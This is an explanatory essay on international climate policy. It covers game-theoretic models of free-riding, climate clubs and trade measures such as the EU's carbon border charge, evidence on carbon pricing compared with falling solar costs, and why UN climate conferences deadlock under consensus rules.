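Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011), in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*, were more hopeful. They proposed that a country that misses its target should cut emissions more in the next period while the others cut less, after which everyone returns to their original shares. The other countries gain from the punishment, so they have no reason to forgive the offender. Kyoto's penalty looks similar, but it didn't let the other countries cut less. The proposal doesn't settle how countries should divide the cuts to begin with, which took up much of the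 bargaining over Kyoto.

Matching promises change the incentives more directly. Suppose cutting a tonne costs a country 3 and is worth 2 to it and 2 to its neighbour. Neither will cut alone. If each promises to match the other's cuts, a country that cuts one tonne gets a total cut of two, which is worth 4 to it and still costs it only 3. But *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* points out that if both countries can go back on their promises, the promises are "cheap talk" and emissions return to where they were.

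Conditional promises may also be unpopular. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) reports three experiments in ten major emitting countries. Other countries' pledges raised public support for climate action only when those pledges were unconditional.

### A known danger line

Cooperation is much easier if everyone knows where disaster begins. Suppose that each of the ten countries with a cost of 3.5 will also lose 20 unless at least eight of them cut emissions. If seven are already cutting, the eighth pays 3.5 and gains 21, so it joins. If only two are cutting, a third would still be too few to prevent the loss, so it has little reason to join. This is a *coordination game*, in which countries will do their part if they trust enough of the others to do theirs.

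Uncertainty about the danger line brings back the free-riding problem. If each extra country that cuts only lowers the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, its effort is worth 1 + 2 = 3 to it, less than the 3.5 it pays. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* recounts how Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg demonstrated this effect in theory and in experiments with volunteers. The climate is closer to the uncertain case, because the limits of 1.5 °C and 2 °C are political goals and scientists can give only wide ranges for the warming at which an ice sheet would collapse.

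### Is free riding really the problem?

Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020) that free riding does not explain climate policy. They reasoned that if it did, governments would act when others acted and do nothing without a treaty to restrain free riders. They found little evidence of either. In their view, the main conflict is within each country, between those who would lose from climate policy, such as coal companies and their workers, and those who would gain.

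Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that the standard models don't make those predictions. The ten-country example supports them on reciprocity. Outside a treaty, a country in that example refuses to cut whether or not the others do, because b is less than c either way. A country whose own benefit exceeded its cost would cut without a treaty. Aklin and Mildenberger maintained their position in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023).

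The critics are right that the test was poor, but its flaws don't show that free riding matters most. US policy on Paris has reversed with each change of president since 2017, while other countries' behaviour has changed much less. Domestic politics explains this pattern better than free riding does. Free riding explains why even willing governments do much less than would be best for the world. Nordhaus calculated that a self-interested country will price carbon at roughly its share of world output times the worldwide damage from a tonne of emissions. If a tonne does $25 of damage worldwide, the United States suffers only about $4 of it.

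Other countries' efforts can also encourage a government to act without any threat or bargain. Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, found that countries tend to increase their climate efforts together, and suggested that governments learn from one another whether green policies are worthwhile. If so, a country that acts early does good beyond its own emissions cuts.

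### Nordhaus's climate club

William Nordhaus, an American economist, proposed changing countries' incentives through a *climate club*. Each member would set a minimum price on carbon, through a tax or permit system, and charge a tariff of a few per cent on everything it imports from non-members. A tariff on all goods is crude, but he meant it to get countries to join, and a simple penalty is hard to evade.

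He illustrated it with the United States deciding whether to join the other rich countries in a club with a $25 carbon price. Joining would leave the country $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out if there were no tariffs, but $44.1 billion better off if the club imposed a 4% tariff on outsiders.

Nordhaus then simulated 44 versions of the club, with the world divided into 15 regions. No region joined without a tariff, and when he started with Kyoto's original members and no tariff, the group always fell apart. With tariffs, the result depended on the carbon price:

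| Carbon price per tonne | Emissions cut if all join | Who joins |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All 15 regions, with tariffs from about 2% |
| $25 | 18% | Nine regions at a 1% tariff, all 15 from about 2% |
| $50 | 36% | 13 regions at a 6% tariff |
| $100 | 72% | Fewer than 15, even at a 10% tariff |

The cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price, but the harm from a given tariff doesn't, so at $100 a ton most regions would rather pay the tariff. A club could therefore get countries to make moderate cuts, but reaching net zero would also require cheaper technology.

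The results depend on outsiders not retaliating. Tariffs on countries still outside the club account for $36.7 billion of the American gain. Without that money, joining would be worth only $7.4 billion to the United States, and retaliation could easily cost more. China answered American tariffs with its own in 2018 and 2025. Nordhaus wanted governments to amend trade law to allow the club's tariffs and prohibit retaliation, but getting outsiders to agree to that is much the same problem as getting them to join. He also warned that the club could damage the world trading system.

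Fairness is a separate difficulty. South Africa joined only 45% of the simulated clubs that had tariffs, compared with 88% for Canada, because it burns so much coal that it loses whether it joins or pays the tariff. Nordhaus would have exempted the poorest countries until they reached middle income, but South Africa is already there. He found that every region would prefer a club with a modest carbon price to no club. Even if he is right, that won't satisfy a government that thinks the countries responsible for most past emissions should pay more.

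The Climate Club that the G7 countries set up in 2022 took the name and left out the tariffs.

### Montreal's trade ban

Every country in the world belongs to the Montreal Protocol, and together they have almost eliminated the worst of the gases that destroy ozone. Barrett's model implies that this combination of full membership and deep cuts is very difficult to achieve. The original text required rich countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the late 1990s. Members later agreed to phase them out completely by 1996, with more time for developing countries.

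Osmani and Tol note that the basic model can't explain such a large membership. A ban on trade with non-members is part of the explanation. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and exporting CFCs to them in 1993. A later ban covered imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators, joined in 1992.

The ten-country model shows how a trade ban can work. Suppose that each member's refusal to trade costs an outsider 0.5, and ignore what the ban costs the members. Joining costs a country 3.5 and brings it a benefit of 1, so it will join if staying out would lose it more than 2.5 in trade. Four members impose a loss of only 2, but six impose a loss of 3, so once six have joined, every other country wants to join. A treaty therefore needs many members from the start. The Montreal Protocol could not enter into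 force until at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it.

*Earth stewardship* attributes the Montreal Protocol's success only partly to the threat of trade restrictions, and that seems right. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that phasing down CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and prevent well over $1 trillion of harm, mostly from skin cancer, even if no other country did the same. The United States had no reason to free ride, because its benefit from acting (b) far exceeded its cost (c).

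Poorer countries had less to gain from the treaty, so its members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to cover the extra cost of switching. China and India joined the treaty within two years. The fund made joining cheap, while countries that stayed out faced a costly trade ban. Kyoto had no trade ban, and developing countries could receive money for projects under it without accepting emissions limits.

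### The EU's carbon border charge

The EU requires its steel mills and other large factories to have a permit for every tonne of CO2 they emit. This gives companies a reason to move production abroad, a shift economists call *carbon leakage*. To prevent it, the EU began applying a Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) in January 2026 to imported iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Bourany (2024) describes it as a "carbon tariff" that rises with the carbon content of the goods, and says it may also prompt trading partners to adopt climate policies.

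An importer brings 1,000 tonnes of steel into the EU from a coal-fired mill that emits 2.2 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel. The importer must buy a certificate for each tonne of CO2, at a price that follows the EU permit price. European mills still get many of their permits free, so the importer gets a matching discount, which falls to zero by 2034. The calculation below assumes a certificate price of €75, about the average permit price in early 2026, and a starting discount of 1.4 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, close to the EU's benchmark for such mills. In 2026 the importer gets 97.5% of that discount.

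| | 2026 | 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from making the steel (tonnes) | 2,200 | 2,200 |
| Discount for free permits (tonnes) | 1,365 | 0 |
| Certificates the importer must buy | 835 | 2,200 |
| Cost | €62,625 | €165,000 |

The EU deducts any carbon price paid in the mill's country. If that country charged €20 a tonne on all the mill's emissions in 2034, it would collect €44,000 and the EU's share would fall to €121,000. An exporting country's government can therefore keep money that would otherwise go to the EU, which is the main way the charge could spread carbon pricing.

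It is too early to know how well the CBAM works. Importers have had to register and record emissions since January, but certificates for 2026 don't go on sale until February 2027, and the first yearly declarations are due that September. The EU has exempted anyone who imports less than 50 tonnes of the covered goods a year, except importers of electricity and hydrogen. This exempts about nine-tenths of importers but only about 1% of the emissions. Some early opposition came from inside the EU, where France and Italy wanted relief for fertilisers because farmers feared higher prices, which fits Aklin and Mildenberger's argument that climate policy is shaped by conflict between domestic winners and losers.

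Foreign governments have both complained and adapted:

- **India** calls the charge unfair to developing countries, and its trade minister has threatened retaliation. When it concluded a trade deal with the EU in January 2026, it won no exemption, only an assurance that it would get any concession the EU gave to others. It is also building its own carbon market.
- **China** extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025. In January 2026 its commerce ministry called the EU's default emissions figures for Chinese goods, which apply when an importer has no verified data, discriminatory and promised to respond.
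- **Russia** brought a complaint to the World Trade Organization in 2025.
- **The United States** secured a promise of "additional flexibilities" in its 2025 trade deal with the EU.
- **Britain** plans a similar charge of its own from 2027.

The Chinese and Indian carbon markets are some evidence that the EU's carbon border charge (CBAM) encourages climate policy elsewhere. But both governments had been planning them before the EU adopted the charge in 2023, so it probably at most sped them up or influenced which industries they covered.

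Nordhaus had predicted that charges on carbon content would do little to bring countries into an agreement, because they cover only what a country exports. The EU buys less than 1% of China's steel. The CBAM also penalises high-carbon shipments, whereas the Montreal Protocol's trade ban penalised whole countries for staying out. China makes about a tenth of its steel in electric furnaces, which emit far less than coal-fired ones. That is many times the amount it sells to Europe, so its exporters could send Europe their cleanest steel and sell the rest elsewhere without closing any blast furnaces.

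## Which cut emissions more, pricing carbon or making clean technology cheap?

To cut emissions, a government can charge people for emitting carbon or subsidize clean technology until it is cheap enough that people choose it. Carbon prices typically have a moderate effect, lowering emissions 5–10% below what they would have been, and researchers have measured this fairly well. Cheap solar and wind power have probably cut emissions more, but nobody has measured both effects in the same way, and some countries used one policy to support the other.

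### How a price finds the cheapest cuts

Suppose two firms each emit 100 tonnes of CO2 a year and the government wants to cut the total by 60 tonnes. At firm A, a power company, the first tonne costs €1 to cut and each further tonne costs €1 more, so the tenth costs €10. At firm B, a cement maker, the first tonne costs €5 and each further tonne costs €5 more, so the tenth costs €50. The total cost of cutting *q* tonnes is therefore *q*²/2 euros for firm A and 5*q*²/2 euros for firm B.

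The government could order each firm to cut 30 tonnes, or it could impose a *carbon tax* of €50 on every tonne they emit. Under the tax, each firm would cut emissions for as long as that costs less than paying the tax, so Firm A would cut 50 tonnes and Firm B would cut 10.

| | A cuts | B cuts | Cost to A | Cost to B | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cuts | 30 | 30 | €450 | €2,250 | €2,700 |
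| Tax of €50 | 50 | 10 | €1,250 | €250 | €1,500 |

(The costs leave out the tax itself, which the government can spend or give back.)

An *emissions trading system* gets the same result by fixing total emissions. The government issues 140 one-tonne permits, gives 70 to each firm and lets them trade. B buys permits to avoid its most expensive cuts, while A makes extra cuts cheaply and sells the permits it no longer needs. They trade until cutting another tonne would cost each firm €50, by which time A has sold B 20 permits for €1,000. Including that payment, the policy costs A €250 and B €1,250, which is less for each than under equal cuts. The government doesn't need to know either firm's costs to achieve this cheaper split.

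A government does need to know the firms' costs to set the tax or cap at the right level. If every tonne costs €20 more to cut than expected, the firms cut only 36 tonnes under the tax. Under the cap they still cut 60, but the permit price rises to €70. If a tonne of CO2 does €50 of damage, the tax gives the better result. The extra 24 tonnes cut under the cap cost an average of €60 each, €10 more than the damage they would have done, which wastes €240. The cap would be better if the damage rose sharply once emissions passed 140 tonnes.

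In 1974 the American economist Martin Weitzman worked out the general rule. On average, a tax beats a cap by

σ² × (*c* − *d*) ÷ 2*c*²

where σ² is the average squared error in the cost estimate, *c* is how steeply the cost of further cuts rises, and *d* is how steeply the damage from further emissions rises. In the example σ is 20, *c* is 5/6 for the two firms together and *d* is zero, which gives €240. A tax is better whenever *c* exceeds *d*. For CO2, *d* is close to zero within any one year, because a single year adds little to the cumulative total that determines warming.

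That is a good argument for a tax, but the EU chose trading because it was easier to pass. A trading system needed only a large majority, whereas EU tax laws need every member government's consent, and a proposed Europe-wide carbon tax had already failed in the 1990s.

### The EU's carbon market

The EU system started in 2005 with power stations and heavy industry. Governments gave away nearly all the permits in the first phase, which ran to the end of 2007, and they gave away too many because they had poor data on firms' emissions. A permit cost about €30 in April 2006, when the first audited figures showed the surplus, and the price halved within days. Firms could not save permits for the next phase, so the price fell to a few cents by late 2007.

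Free permits also made power companies a lot of money. A company that uses a free permit gives up the chance to sell it, so companies added the permits' market value to the price of electricity. This preserved the incentive to burn less coal, but customers were paying for permits the companies had received for free.

The second phase, from 2008 to 2012, coincided with a recession. Factories produced less and needed fewer permits, while cheap credits from Kyoto projects added to the supply. Firms could now save unused permits, so the price did not fall to zero. But by 2013 they had about 2 billion spare permits, more than a year's emissions. In the third phase, most power companies had to buy their permits at auction, under a single EU cap that fell each year. The surplus still kept the price below €10 for most of the next five years.

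The EU set up the Market Stability Reserve in 2019 because a surplus of permits was pushing down prices, as Respekt's *Europoslanci schválili úpravu systému povolenek ETS* explains. Each year the Commission counts the permits in circulation. If there are more than 833 million, it holds some back from the next auctions and puts them in the reserve. The count for 2025 was 1,023 million, which means withholding about 190 million. Since 2023 the EU has also cancelled any permits in the reserve above 400 million. It has cancelled more than 3 billion so far, equal to nearly three years of the system's current emissions.

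Cancelling permits also reduced an older problem, which economists call the waterbed effect. Under a fixed cap, a country that closes a coal plant or subsidises solar power frees permits for others to use, so total emissions don't fall. The reserve now absorbs some of the freed permits, and the EU can cancel them.

Prices rose once traders expected the reserve to make permits scarce, and in February 2023 they briefly passed €100. They averaged €83 that year, €65 in 2024 and €74 in 2025, according to *EU carbon markets 2026* (2026), a report by ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator. Prices reached €90 in January 2026 and fell to €64 in March, when governments were about to review the system and conflict in the Middle East had made energy expensive.

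High permit prices brought opposition that a €5 price never did. In April 2026 the Commission proposed to stop cancelling permits. Governments and the European Parliament agreed instead to raise the threshold for cancelling them from 400 to 700 million, and the Parliament approved this on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, as Adnkronos' *Ets, l'Europarlamento cambia le regole del mercato della CO₂* reports. In July the Commission had also proposed letting companies keep free permits for longer and use international credits from 2036. From 2031 firms would get free permits only if they invested in cleaner production, but the lead negotiator on the Parliament's industry committee wanted to drop that condition, according to Dekarbo update's *Reforma emisních povolenek se komplikuje*. The industry committee could not agree on a position, and the environment committee postponed its vote to 7 December.

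The EU created a second trading system in 2023 for heating and road fuel. It was due to start in 2027, but governments worried about fuel bills and postponed it to 2028. In June 2026 they agreed to release 40 million extra permits whenever the price passes €45, up to twice a year (Dey and Abnett 2026, *EU agrees stronger price controls for new carbon market*, Reuters). This moves the system some way from a fixed quantity of permits towards a fixed price. In November eight countries, including Germany and Spain, asked the Commission not to postpone the start again.

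### How much carbon prices have cut

Emissions from electricity, heat and industry under the EU system have fallen by 50% since 2005, and the European Commission (2025) says the system contributed to the fall. The carbon price caused only part of it. Over the same years, governments also subsidised wind and solar power, and there was a deep recession.

Researchers isolate the effect of a carbon price by comparing actual emissions with an estimate of what they would have been without it. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations*, combined 80 such studies, covering 21 carbon taxes and trading systems. On average, introducing a carbon price reduced emissions by 10.4%. The reduction was 7.3% for the EU's trading system, 5.4% for British Columbia's tax and 13.1% for China's trial carbon markets.

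The average is probably too high because of publication bias. Journals are more likely to publish clear results, and a small, noisy study gets a clear result mainly when it happens to overestimate the effect. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues corrected for this by keeping only the estimates precise enough to detect a realistic effect, about 30% of them. The average fell to 6.8%, with an uncertainty range of 5.6% to 8.1%.

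They contrast their results with a well-known 2021 review by the political scientist Jessica Green, which found that carbon pricing cut emissions by 0–2%. But Green's figure is per year, while theirs is a constant gap between actual emissions and what emissions would have been without the price. A cut of 1–2% a year adds up to 5–10% in five years, so the two results are closer than they seem.

More surprisingly, places with higher carbon prices did not make larger cuts. China's trial markets charged less than $8 a tonne and cut emissions more than the EU did at $20. One reason is that China had more cheap cuts available. Companies may also have taken the price as a sign that the government was serious. Raising a price can still help, since studies of fuel show that people eventually use 0.31–0.85% less of it when its price rises by 1%. The evidence is also far from complete, because the researchers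 found no study of 18 of the 38 schemes that existed by 2015.

The EU system covers only plants above a certain size, which allowed Jonathan Colmer and colleagues to compare French manufacturers inside it with similar ones outside in *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* They found that the system made firms cut emissions by 14–16%, with no detectable loss of output. The firms had invested in cleaner equipment and showed no sign of having moved dirty production elsewhere. Permits were free and prices were low in those years, so the result supports the theory that a permit gives a firm a reason to cut emissions even when the firm got it free.

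### Why Sweden kept its tax and Canada didn't

Sweden introduced a carbon tax in 1991 as part of a reform that also cut income taxes. The tax began at 250 kronor a tonne and has risen to about 1,500, or more than €130, one of the highest carbon prices in the world. Industry long paid a much lower rate. Households could often avoid the tax on heating oil by connecting to district heating, which supplies a neighbourhood from a central plant, increasingly one that burns wood waste. Julius Andersson estimated in 2019 that the carbon tax and a sales tax on fuel together cut Sweden's transport emissions by almost 11%, and that most of the reduction came from the carbon tax.

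British Columbia began taxing carbon in 2008 at 10 Canadian dollars a tonne and returned the money through tax cuts. The opposition campaigned against the tax in the 2009 election and lost. The province froze the rate from 2012 to 2018, then raised it to 80 dollars by 2024.

The rest of Canada shows how quickly a carbon tax can lose support. From 2019 the federal government charged for carbon in fuel wherever a province had no adequate system, and rebated most of the money to households. Parliament's budget office found that most households got back more than the charge cost them directly. But the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, made "axe the tax" his slogan while people were angry about inflation. Mark Carney, a Liberal and a long-standing supporter of carbon pricing, became prime minister in March 2025 and set the charge to zero from April. British Columbia ended its consumer tax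 the same day. World revenue from carbon taxes fell by 20% that year, largely because of Canada, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*.

Rebates did not protect Canada's carbon tax the way economists had hoped. In 2022, Matto Mildenberger and colleagues found that many Canadians underestimated their rebate, and that telling them the correct amount did not make them more supportive of the tax. Drivers saw the charge every time they filled up, while the rebate arrived in their bank accounts four times a year. Canada kept its carbon price for large industrial emitters, a charge that voters rarely notice.

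Carbon pricing is still spreading worldwide. The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) counts 87 taxes and trading systems that together cover just over 29% of greenhouse gas emissions, up from 80 systems a year earlier. The average price is nearly $21 a tonne, double what it was a decade ago but far below the price in Sweden or the EU.

### Wright's law

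The alternative to pricing carbon is to make clean technology so cheap that countries would choose it even if they cared nothing for the climate. A country has no reason to free ride once cutting emissions costs it less than it gains from the cut.

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, noticed that the labour needed to build a plane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. Many other products follow the same pattern, now called Wright's law:

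cost now = starting cost × (total built now ÷ total built at the start)^(−*w*)

The fall in cost with each doubling, called the learning rate, is 1 − 2^(−*w*). A learning rate of 20% corresponds to a *w* of about 0.32.

Solar panels have had a learning rate of about 20% since the 1970s, meaning that their cost falls by about 20% each time capacity doubles. World solar capacity grew from about 40 gigawatts in 2010 to about 1,865 gigawatts at the end of 2024, a 47-fold increase, or about five and a half doublings. Wright's law implies that the cost should have fallen to 0.8^5.5, or 29% of its starting level. The International Renewable Energy Agency found an even larger fall for building a large solar farm, of 87%, to 13% of the starting level.

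The law also describes a correlation in which causation runs both ways, since people build more panels when panels get cheaper. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik tried to separate the causes by examining what had changed in the panels and factories between 1980 and 2012. They attributed about 60% of the fall in cost to policies that created a market for panels. Research mattered more in the early decades, and larger factories mattered more after 2001.

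Not every technology gets cheaper with practice. France's nuclear reactors became more expensive as it built more of them. Costs seem to fall fastest for small, standard products that factories can make by the million, such as solar panels and batteries. A strategy that relies on learning to lower costs is therefore less useful for things built one at a time.

### Who paid for cheap solar

Early buyers of solar panels paid for cost reductions that mostly benefited later buyers. The United States bought panels for satellites, and Japan subsidised rooftop systems in the 1990s, but Germans paid the most. A German law passed in 2000 guaranteed owners of solar panels about 50 cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, many times what the power was worth. By 2010, Germany had more than two-fifths of the world's solar capacity, despite not being a sunny country. Electricity customers paid for solar and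 other renewable power through a surcharge that reached nearly 7 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2017, almost a quarter of a household's bill.

Subsidizing solar power was an extremely expensive way for Germany to cut its own emissions. But Germany's share of world emissions is so small that it may have achieved more by helping to make solar power cheap in India and Pakistan than it could by eliminating its own emissions. Other countries got the cheap panels without paying the surcharge. Germans seem to have accepted the cost partly because they wanted to replace nuclear power and hoped to lead a new industry.

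China got most of the solar industry. Its manufacturers first made panels for German customers, with cheap loans and land from local governments. When European subsidies shrank after 2011, the Chinese government began to pay for large numbers of panels in China. The International Energy Agency reported in 2022 that China had invested more than $50 billion in solar factories since 2011, ten times as much as Europe, and had over 80% of the world's capacity at every stage of production.

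The United States made its largest effort in 2022, when the Inflation Reduction Act offered tax credits for clean power, electric cars and clean-technology factories. Supporters expected the credits to be hard to repeal because most of the new factories were going to Republican districts. In 2024, 18 House Republicans asked their leaders not to repeal all of them. But in July 2025 Congress passed a bill that ended the electric car credits from that October, with only two House Republicans voting against it. Under the bill, wind and solar farms could still get credits only if they started construction within a year or were operating by the end of 2027.

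So subsidies are not politically safe either. When Canada dropped its charge, the incentive ended too. Repealing US tax credits, by contrast, slows construction in the United States but cannot make solar panels expensive again in the rest of the world. The United States also has tariffs, which can keep panels expensive there.

### The search for large falls in emissions

In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024) used a machine-learning method to find sudden, lasting falls in emissions that population, economic growth and similar trends could not explain. They then checked which of 1,500 policies, adopted in 41 countries between 1998 and 2022, had come into force at about the same time, and identified 63 successful interventions. Most evaluations instead start with a policy and look for its effect.

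Most of these were combinations of policies. Britain cut emissions from electricity with a minimum carbon price, subsidies for renewables and a plan to close its coal plants. Bans on coal power or petrol cars had no large effect by themselves, but they had one when governments combined them with taxes or prices. OECD's *What works* (2025) adds that carbon pricing has worked less reliably in developing countries' power sectors, partly because carbon prices there were too low. The good results from China's trial markets can still fit with this finding, because those markets were regional and a fall of 13% in one province is easy to miss in national figures.

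Combinations of policies may look more effective than they are, because a government determined to cut emissions tends to adopt several at once. A mix can reflect that determination as well as cause the success. The total savings were also small, since Stechemesser and colleagues estimate that the 63 successes saved between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes of CO2, at most 5% of one year's emissions. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to analysis of 1,500 climate policies*, Michael Grubb, a climate policy researcher at University College London, called the study the most sophisticated to date but pointed out that it counts only large breaks, so it misses thousands of smaller measures whose effects build up. It would also miss the effect of steadily falling solar costs.

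### What each side concedes

Carbon-pricing schemes cover 29% of the world's emissions. If each had cut the emissions it covers by 6.8–10.4%, together they would prevent roughly 1.2 to 2 billion tonnes a year. Wind and solar farms produced about 4,600 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, according to the think tank Ember. If all of it had replaced fossil power that emits 0.7 tonnes per megawatt-hour, it would have prevented about 3.2 billion tonnes.

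Both figures could be far off. Most of the carbon-price studies cover early years with low prices, and many newer schemes haven't been evaluated. Some wind and solar power met new demand and replaced nothing, and carbon prices made some of it profitable. Still, the second figure leaves out electric cars, and wind and solar output is growing much faster than the share of emissions covered by a carbon price. Cheap technology has probably cut emissions more so far, and the gap will probably grow.

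Economists who favour pricing mostly accept that a price isn't enough. A company that develops a better battery can't stop competitors from learning from it, so it invests less in research than would be best for society, even if carbon is priced correctly. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues showed in a 2012 model that the best policy combines a carbon tax with research subsidies, and that a tax alone would have to be much higher. Prices do encourage some invention. Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre found that the EU's carbon market raised low-carbon patenting by the firms it regulates by up to 10%, but those firms hold so few patents that the European total rose by only about 1%.

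Building cheap solar farms doesn't by itself close old coal plants. China has built more solar power than any other country and is still the largest emitter. When clean energy reduces demand for coal and oil, their prices fall, and other buyers may burn more. Some emissions cuts will also never pay for themselves. A cement works that captures its CO2 will always have higher costs than one that releases it, however cheap the equipment becomes, so its owner will need a carbon price, a subsidy or a law to make capture worthwhile.

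## Why do UN climate conferences deadlock?

A government can tax carbon or subsidise solar panels on its own, but a decision at a COP needs the consent of nearly 200 governments because the members of the UNFCCC have never agreed on how to vote. Any large bloc can therefore stop a decision. The blocs disagree about how plainly to say that the world must stop burning fossil fuels and about how much rich countries should pay poorer ones.

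### The rule nobody adopted

The UNFCCC required its members to agree by consensus on rules of procedure at COP1 in 1995. Rule 42 of the draft allowed governments to decide by a two-thirds vote if all efforts at consensus failed. This was an ordinary provision, since, according to Grist, most UN bodies, including the General Assembly, allow votes in at least some circumstances.

*The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* (Depledge, 2024) describes the fight over whether decisions should require consensus. COP1 was about to consider negotiating a stronger treaty, and Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other oil exporters wanted to be able to block it. American lobbyists with links to fossil fuel and car companies advised them, openly passing notes to delegates during meetings until the chair banned anyone without a government badge from the floor. Some rich countries, including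 the United States and France, helped the oil exporters by insisting on consensus for decisions about money, since recipients would always outvote donors.

UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Rules of Procedure* (1996) puts the rival versions of rule 42, on voting, in square brackets, and they are still there. Each COP applies the rest of the draft and leaves that rule out. Adopting it would take consensus, so any country that wants to keep its veto can block it. In 2011 Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed amending the convention itself, which takes only a three-quarters majority. But each government would then have had to ratify the amendment, so the voting rule might have applied to only some members. The proposal never won enough support, and Goodfellow's *The COP we need* (2026) reports that COP31 shelved it again on its first day.

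### What chairs can get away with

The UNFCCC doesn't define consensus. In practice the chair asks for objections, declares that there are none and bangs a gavel, so much depends on whether the chair acknowledges an objection. In Cancún in 2010, Bolivia objected to the main agreement. The COP's president, Patricia Espinosa of Mexico, replied that consensus "does not mean unanimity" and declared the text adopted. Later presidents ignored requests to speak from Russia in Doha in 2012 and Nicaragua in Paris in 2015.

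Overruling objections works best against a country with few allies. Russia retaliated for being overruled at Doha in 2012 by demanding a debate on how the UNFCCC makes decisions, and the dispute blocked the work of one of its negotiating bodies for a whole session in 2013. In 2018 Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States refused to "welcome" an IPCC report, and the proposed text was not adopted.

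*Unanimity or standing aside* (2023) argues that chairs should interpret consensus more broadly, and says they can do so without changing any rule. That would stop a single government from holding up the rest. It would also make the result depend more on who objects and who is chairing, since a large country would be harder to ignore than Bolivia.

### Hosts and presidents

The presidency normally rotates among the UN's five regional groups, and the members of each group have to agree on a host. This lets a country block a host over an unrelated dispute. Russia opposed any EU country as host of COP29, and Azerbaijan got the conference only after Armenia, with which it had recently been at war, lifted its objection. If nobody else can host, the meeting goes to Bonn, where the secretariat is.

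Türkiye and Australia both wanted to host COP31 and took three years to reach a deal, according to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm. Under the deal, Türkiye hosted the conference and ran its programme of voluntary pledges, while Australia led the negotiations, according to C2ES, an American climate think tank. Murat Kurum, the Turkish environment minister, was the COP's president, and Chris Bowen, the Australian climate minister, was "president of negotiations".

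A conference president calls on speakers and rules on points of order, but the informal powers matter more. The president chooses which groups to consult, writes the compromise text and decides when to release it. A president cannot impose a result, and a president's background is a poor guide to what the conference will agree. For example, Sultan Al Jaber ran Abu Dhabi's state oil company while he presided over COP28, the first COP to call for a transition away from fossil fuels.

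### What the lobbyist counts measure

Kick Big Polluters Out, a coalition of campaign groups, checks the participant lists at each COP for fossil fuel lobbyists. UA.News' *COP31 industry delegates outnumber vulnerable countries* reports that the coalition found 2,456 at COP28, 1,773 at COP29 and 1,602 at COP30, where they were one in every 25 participants. That ratio depends on who counts as a participant. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025) gives 56,118 people registered to attend COP30 in person, which would make the ratio one in 35. Leaving out support and secretariat staff makes it about one in 26.

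Kick Big Polluters Out counted differently in 2026, so its new figure is not comparable with the old ones. *Big Polluters at the COP31 climate talks* (2026) covers 103 companies and associations with poor scores for their lobbying on climate policy, of which only 60 are fossil fuel groups. The largest delegation, with 29 people, came from an association that promotes emissions trading, and the list also includes banks and Amazon. By the coalition's breakdown of badges, the 103 groups had 501 delegates, 31 of them on countries' official negotiating teams. The coalition points out that they outnumbered the delegates of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines by 100 to 1, but that ratio is high mostly because the island state sent about five people.

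Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026) notes that attending a COP is not the same as influencing it. Lobbyist counts also miss people. The same article cites a Transparency International finding that 19% of the people on national delegations had not disclosed their relationship to the delegation. The counts also leave out a Saudi official who defends oil exports, because he is a negotiator. The notes passed to delegates in the 1990s suggest that a few advisers with access to the right government can matter more than hundreds of people in the corridors.

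### Who caused the warming?

The UNFCCC's principle of common but differentiated responsibilities doesn't settle which countries are most responsible, because that depends on whether one counts past or current emissions, and whether one counts them in total or per person. The table takes fossil CO2 emissions since 1850 from the Global Carbon Budget and 2024 emissions from EDGAR. The per-person figures use today's population.

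| | Share since 1850 | Share in 2024 | Tonnes per person in 2024 | Tonnes since 1850 per person alive today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24% | 12% | 13 | about 1,200 |
| European Union | 17% | 6% | 5.5 | about 700 |
| China | 15% | 33% | 9 | about 190 |
| India | 3% | 8% | 2 | about 40 |

Americans and Europeans prefer to cite the second column, where China emits far more than the two combined. India prefers to cite either of the last two columns. China's position has changed most since 1992, because its emissions per person are now well above Europe's, though its historical total per person is still much lower.

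The Saudi claim that Arab nations produced less than 2% of historical emissions depends on assigning emissions to the country that burns the fuel, as standard figures do. Emissions from oil that Saudi Arabia sells to Japan therefore count as Japan's. Even by this method, Saudi Arabia now emits more per person than the United States.

### Promises of money

In 2009 rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. By the OECD's count, they mobilised $83 billion in 2020 and first passed the goal in 2022, with $116 billion.

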